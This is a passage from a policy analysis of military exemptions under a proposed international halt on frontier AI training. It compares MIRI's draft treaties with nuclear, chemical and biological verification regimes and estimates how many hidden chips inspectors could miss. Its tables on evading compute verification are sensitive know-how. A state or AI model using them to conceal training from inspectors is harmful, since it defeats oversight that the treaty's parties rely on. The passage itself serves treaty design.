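A ministry that expects its exemption to be renewed has little reason to wind down its training program. It would keep its training site open and its staff employed during the talks, since rebuilding a team would take much longer than the talks. After seventeen years of renewals, American agencies had good reason to expect that Section 702 would be renewed again. The parties could weaken a ministry's expectation of renewal by requiring it to close the training site and remove the site's fast connections on the expiry date, even if they were still negotiating.

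The risk is greater if a government expects the halt itself to end. Suppose the halt lasts five years, as Finke proposes, and the example state adds 10,000 H100-equivalents a year, all officially for running models. By the end it would have 70,000. It could then match Grok 4's training run in under three months, compared with ten months on its original 20,000 chips. It would also have used its exempt allowance to test the methods for that run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition would track newly made chips, so the other parties should at least see the build-up.

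Early withdrawal would raise the same difficulty. Finke bases the four months' notice on the time it takes to build a data centre, but an exempt army already has one. In four months the example state could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP on its existing chips, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Claude Opus 4.

The exemption should end well before the halt does. With a two-year exemption inside a five-year halt, inspectors would have three years to confirm that the training site had closed, and the state's expertise in large training runs would become slightly outdated. If both ended on the same day, the expiry date would never restrict the armed forces, because they would go straight from the exemption to having no limit.

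## Confidential reporting to an international body, and how it is checked

Inspectors can confirm that a training site has closed only if they knew it existed. A compute ceiling, a limit on fine-tuning and an expiry date all depend on armed forces reporting which chips they have and how they use them. The parties could make this reporting the main condition of the exemption, so that armed forces could train models as long as they reported the work in confidence to an international body.

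Reporting alone would restrict very little. The example state could declare all 20,000 of its H100-equivalents and report 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training at the end of the year without breaking any rule. The reports matter because nobody can enforce the other limits without them, and because a government that knows roughly what its rival's army is doing has less reason to assume the worst.

### What an army would declare, and when

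Scher and colleagues ask each state for a register of chips and a report on every sizeable training run. The register, due within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. It gives the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States must update it at least every 90 days. They must also announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body has arranged to certify its destruction, so a ministry could not reduce its declared stock by reporting chips as faulty.

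The draft requires a report before any run above 10^22 FLOP. The report must include the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP, and the technical body approves in advance a set of small changes that the operator may make during the run. The report does not have to state the model's purpose, although the technical body may request further documents. A military exemption would need to require a stated purpose, if only so that the parties could later check whether a model declared for signals analysis had been used in a company's product.

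These intervals are long enough for a large training run. The example state could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP before its first register was due. Between two updates it could perform 1.5 × 10^26, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the whole training of Claude Opus 4. Scher and colleagues therefore also want continuous monitoring at every registered site, using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the technical body decided that its methods could not establish what a site's chips were doing, the site would have to switch them off. A defence ministry would probably try to remove that rule before any other, because refusing to admit the instruments would then mean closing the data centre.

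### Two drafts that disagree about who sees the reports

MIRI has published two versions of its draft agreement, which differ on who sees the reports. In the version accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an International Superintelligence Agency receives the reports and keeps them confidential (Article IV). It shares information about a declared run only if it decides that the run violates the treaty, and then it gives every party enough to judge the matter. Under the version in the 2025 report by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering or withholding anything.

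| | Version published with the book | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads reports on lawful runs | the agency | the technical body, the United States and China |
| Who approves a run | the agency; 30 days of silence counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | US and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | a majority of the Executive Council | every member of the Executive Council |
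| Access to a suspected site | within 24 hours | within 24 hours |
| Challenge inspections in one state | at most 20 a year | at most 20 a year |

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site that a state has not declared, or where someone suspects forbidden work. *Article X* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and the 2025 report keeps that sentence. The report's change to the voting rule matters more, because the United States and China have vetoes in its Council and could each block an inspection of their own bases.

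Under the 2025 report, the US armed forces' confidential reports would be kept from everyone except Beijing. A third country such as France would be worse off, because it would send its army's reports to two rivals and receive neither of theirs. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much easier for a ministry to accept, and it also limits what others learn from the agency's tests. Under its Article XIII, foreign officials may hear which tests the agency ran and perhaps see a summary, but no state gets a model it did not train unless the owner agrees.

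Scher and colleagues favour passing everything on because they believe that neither the United States nor China would rely on an agency's word about the other. Each would insist on analysing the evidence itself, so a report that the rival cannot read would do little to reassure it. But inspection has served as cover for spying before. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used the UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq, as Iraq had long alleged. Generals who remember this will not want foreign inspectors near training data made up of intercepted messages.

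There is precedent both for states inspecting each other and for inspection by an international body. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* sorted 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms-control agreements by who did the checking. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In wider agreements, they did so under about half the mechanisms, and an international body did the rest. The 2025 report uses mutual inspection, the usual method in two-state agreements, in an agreement meant for the whole world.

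Scher and colleagues also outline an intermediate arrangement as an early step towards their full agreement. The United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures once a year about their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not the models' parameters or algorithms. Each side would also warn the other before major training runs. A defence ministry might accept this because it gives away no code or data, but the rival could not check the figures from the disclosure alone.

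### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has had a rule for this kind of military exemption since the early 1970s. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards. The IAEA's standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, applies safeguards to nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor is military but not a weapon, so the treaty does not forbid it and the standard inspections do not obviously cover it.

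The Agency's older rules were stricter. They required it to ensure, as far as it could, that its assistance did not "further any military purpose" (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). According to Rauf's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), Italy and Germany pointed out during the NPT negotiations that the treaty left non-weapon military uses outside inspection. Both countries then helped get paragraph 14 into the standard agreement.

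Under paragraph 14, a state that wants to take uranium out of safeguards for a permitted military use tells the Agency. It confirms that the material is not subject to an earlier promise of purely peaceful use and will not be used to make weapons while inspections are suspended. The state and the Agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. During that time, the state keeps the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The Agency must consent to the arrangement, but its consent covers only timing, procedure and reporting, and may not involve approval or classified knowledge of the military activity.

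The Agency therefore knows the amount and enrichment of the uranium removed, but cannot inspect it. Rauf calls this a safeguards gap. Inspectors lose what they call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that cameras, seals and measurements normally provide. The gap is large for Australia, whose planned American submarines run on weapon-grade uranium and never need refuelling. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in such uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and outside estimates put a single submarine's fuel at several hundred kilograms.

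#### Where the talks stand

No state has completed a paragraph 14 arrangement. Canada planned a nuclear-powered fleet in 1987 but dropped the plan in 1989. Australia agreed with Britain and the United States in 2021, under the AUKUS pact, to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and asked to begin talks in March 2023. Brazil has been talking to the Agency since about 2022 about a submarine of its own design. Brazil's agreement, which it shares with Argentina, has its own version of the clause. Both negotiations were still open in November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*.

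In September 2026, South Korea became the third country to seek such an arrangement when it formally notified the Agency that it wanted to start consultations (*IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, The Korea Times, 2026). The first technical meeting followed on 8 October. South Korea plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, far below weapon grade. The Agency asked it to consider "possible transparency measures". A senior South Korean official told reporters that the main difficulty was letting inspectors verify that no material had been diverted while protecting military secrets, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

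Governments also disagree about who should decide how the Agency monitors naval reactor fuel. The agenda for the Agency's Board of Governors meeting on 18 November 2026 had separate items on naval reactors in Australia, Brazil and South Korea (ПРАЙМ, *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду*, 2026). China's ambassador said that the Board and all member states should settle how the Agency monitors South Korea's fuel. According to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, the US State Department replied that the Agency already had the authority to negotiate.

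China has raised similar objections to AUKUS for years. In September, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (2026) responded for the three AUKUS governments in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*. It defended every state's right to negotiate "directly and confidentially" with the Agency, and said Australia's arrangement would go to the Board once Australia and the Agency had agreed it. Both sides have reasonable concerns, because outsiders cannot judge an exemption they have not seen, and a state will not discuss its submarines candidly in front of 35 governments.

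#### A paragraph 14 for chips

A halt could use the same arrangement. A ministry would tell the technical body how many chips it was taking out of monitoring and of what type, but nothing about the work. The number and type of chips would replace quantity and composition.

The bargain is much weaker for chips than for uranium. Inspectors can measure a submarine's spent fuel when it returns to peaceful use, so they would notice if uranium were missing. Chips look the same after a year of forbidden training as they did before. If a party declared a total of 20,000 H100-equivalents, the others would know only that it might have used up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year for training. The clause is tolerable only if it covers a small number of chips, such as 320 H100-equivalents, which could produce 10^25 FLOP in a year.

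The uranium is under safeguards before it leaves them, so the Agency starts with a measured quantity rather than the state's own claim. This feature is well worth copying, so chips should enter the register, and inspectors should count them, before any become exempt. The parties should also write the arrangement into the treaty, because Australia's talks have lasted more than three years and a FLOP limit would become much less restrictive in that time.

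### Chemical declarations and biological forms

Military laboratories make small amounts of nerve agent within the chemical convention's one-tonne limit, and their governments must report what they make. The convention's confidentiality annex entitles every party to the declarations of every other. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) grades sensitive information by how much harm its release could do, and limits who may handle each grade. A military laboratory therefore knows that its rivals can read how much agent it made, but not how its gas masks perform.

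Under the convention's rules for challenge inspections, the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. This "managed access" works because inspectors can detect a forbidden chemical by sampling a pipe, even when the machines around it are covered. In a data centre, the computers themselves are the evidence, so a right to log them off would defeat the inspection.

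Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may request a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote, a far higher bar than the single veto in MIRI's 2025 report. A party whose doubts remain unresolved 60 days after it asked the Council for help may also seek a special session of all the members. No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples in England but did not ask to see a Russian site. A government that demands an inspection risks being wrong, revealing how it got its information, and facing a demand in return. The right may still deter some cheating, but drafters should not expect parties to use it often.

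The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Since 1987 its parties have exchanged yearly forms as a "confidence-building measure", covering high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and, since 1991, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Nobody checks the forms, and in recent years only about half of the parties have sent one. The Soviet Union submitted forms from the start but left out the biological weapons programme it was running, the largest in history. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

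| Regime | What a state reports | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine fuel, paragraph 14 | total quantity and composition | the IAEA | nobody, until the fuel returns |
| Chemical convention | sites, and amounts made, used and stored | the OPCW and the other parties | international inspectors |
| Biological convention | laboratories, outbreaks, vaccine plants, past programmes | the other parties; some states publish | nobody |
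| MIRI, version with the book | code, FLOP, supervised access to data | the agency | the agency |
| MIRI, 2025 report | chips, code, data, FLOP | the technical body, the United States, China | all three |

A military exemption that required reports but did not check them would resemble the declaration forms under the Biological Weapons Convention. A dishonest government could file a false report and continue prohibited work, while honest governments would reveal information about their military programs.

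### Correct declarations that leave things out

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration and a complete one. If an army declares 20,000 chips at two sites and inspectors count 20,000 there, the declaration is correct. It is complete only if the army has no chips elsewhere, which inspectors cannot establish by counting chips at those two sites.

The IAEA learned in Iraq that checking the material a state declares is different from finding what it hasn't declared. In a paper for its 1989 General Conference, the IAEA described safeguards under INFCIRC/153 as covering a state's whole fuel cycle by verifying nuclear material "at certain strategic points". Iraq had accepted a safeguards agreement of this type, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. As late as November 1990, they found the declared material in order.

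After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War the following year, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. They found a weapons programme that had employed thousands of people and tried several ways of enriching uranium. One used huge magnets, a method the United States had largely abandoned after the 1940s. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying the equipment away. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter before the war.

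The Agency's Board answered in May 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which each state may add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it reports research on the fuel cycle, the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge rotors, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site, and wipe surfaces for particles of uranium. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other European states also requires them to report the quantities, uses and locations of nuclear material exempt from safeguards because the amounts are small.

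South Korea shows what the change achieved. Its protocol took effect in 2004, and that year the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The Agency first concluded in 2007 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, and has repeated that conclusion every year since (VOA's *미국 “IAEA-한국 핵잠 검증 협의 환영”* gives both dates). Since this took about three years in a fairly open democracy with a small programme, a drafter should not expect a quick verdict on whether a large military has declared all its chips.

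The protocol also suggests what a compute declaration should include. Chips need fast network equipment, cooling and power, so an army could declare its purchases of those too, and inspectors could look for purchases that the declared sites do not explain. Inspectors would have no equivalent of the wipe test, which detects enriched uranium particles that survive years of cleaning, because a finished training run leaves no such residue.

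### Checking a sensitive site without reading its secrets

Arms inspectors have sometimes been able to check one fact about a weapon without learning much else. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz write that experts built a detector that could tell them apart by their neutron emissions, because the SS-20 carried a different arrangement of warheads. They add that AI has no comparable test.

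In the closest proposal, an army would log every job its chips ran. Baker and colleagues split verification into checking that the declared jobs are what the army says they are and checking that known data centres did nothing else. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Power meters and other sensors would show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the site could have done.

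Inspectors can often detect cheating by re-running a random sample of the log. Suppose the log has 1,000 entries of equal size and ten are false. If inspectors re-run 100 at random, they have about a 65% chance of hitting at least one false entry. This means repeating a tenth of the site's computing on someone else's machines. On the example state's chips, the ten false entries would hide about 6 × 10^24 FLOP a year, a little over half of a 10^25 ceiling.

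The power meters are the weaker half of the checks. If inspectors could estimate the example state's total computing to within 5%, the computing they could not account for could equal the work of 1,000 chips, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, which is three times the ceiling. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem in large plants. Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measuring error of 1% would amount to 80 kilograms, and the IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

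Much of the technology does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list the missing pieces, among them:

- tests that detect code and data built to fool a partial re-run
- a way to predict how much power a given job should use
- devices that can read the traffic between chips and confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job
- enclosures for servers that reveal tampering

The list also includes the small cluster that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. The cluster would have to run an army's code on that army's data, so American officers would have to believe that no Chinese engineer had altered it, and Chinese officers would have to believe the same of American engineers.

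Other methods are closer to use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device would sit beside a chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Security features already in some Nvidia chips could let a foreign body test a finished model without either side seeing the other's data, though the chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state. The 2025 report cites an estimate of two to five years for controls built into chips that could withstand a state willing to cheat but afraid of being caught.

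Until then, Scher and Thiergart say, physical access can often replace the technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check cables immediately. This helps with commercial data centres but not with military ones, because physical access is what armies most want to refuse. An exemption that takes effect before the devices are ready therefore means either less secrecy or less assurance.

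Cameras and seals are a partial solution because they let inspectors monitor a room without reading what its machines are doing. Uppsala University (2026) found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA, for example, runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. For AI, Uppsala University suggests mainly monitoring computing continuously, with visits as a backstop. At a listed military site, cameras and seals could show that 320 chips stayed in the training room and that nobody rewired the rest.

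### Finding chips that nobody declared

Everything above concerns sites the inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues estimate which data centres inspectors could find, and the compute formula converts those estimates into amounts of training per year.

| Undeclared cluster, H100-equivalents | Chance of finding it | Power for the chips alone | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
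| 10,000 | likely | 7 megawatts | 3 × 10^26 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | unclear | 700 kilowatts | 3 × 10^25 | 12 days |
| 100 | poor | 70 kilowatts | 3 × 10^24 | 4 months |

Scher and colleagues judge that satellites and electricity records work well for detecting clusters of 10,000 chips or more. At 1,000 chips, satellite images help only a little, and inspectors rely on sales records, interviews, site visits and informers. Armed forces can hide a cluster of this size more easily, because a large base may already draw several megawatts and routinely keeps strangers out.

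Sales records already miss many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Most of those chips may be in ordinary commercial use, and the Chinese government could find and declare them. But even 100,000 H100s can perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, 300 times a ceiling of 10^25, so a small error in tracing the smuggled chips would matter more than anything the army reported.

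Given these figures, the parties can enforce a ceiling only down to a certain level. To double a yearly ceiling of 10^26 FLOP in secret, an army would need about 3,200 hidden chips running all year, which foreign intelligence might well notice. Doubling a ceiling of 10^25 would take 320 chips, which would be harder to find. Doubling 10^24 would take 32, which the parties could expect to find only through an informer. With present methods, they could verify a ceiling somewhere between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 with some confidence, but would have to rely mostly on trust for a lower one.

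A low ceiling still limits an army that hides chips, because the army would add its hidden training to whatever the ceiling allowed. An army with 1,000 hidden chips could do 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training a year under a ceiling of 10^25, less than a third of the 1.3 × 10^26 it could do under a ceiling of 10^26. A low ceiling restricts an honest army more than a dishonest one, but that is a reason to spend money on finding hidden chips rather than to raise the limit.

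The parties could exempt military training from the FLOP limit but still require all military chips to be registered. Any unregistered cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would then be a violation, whatever it was used for. A ministry could not excuse one as secret but lawful work, and inspectors would only have to prove that it existed.

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth, and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the rest, down to 16 chips. A two-year exemption that began with the halt would expire at about the time the inspectors finished counting, so for most of that period they would be checking the armed forces' declarations against an incomplete count. The parties could delay the exemption until the clusters above 100 chips had been counted, a little over three months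 into the halt.
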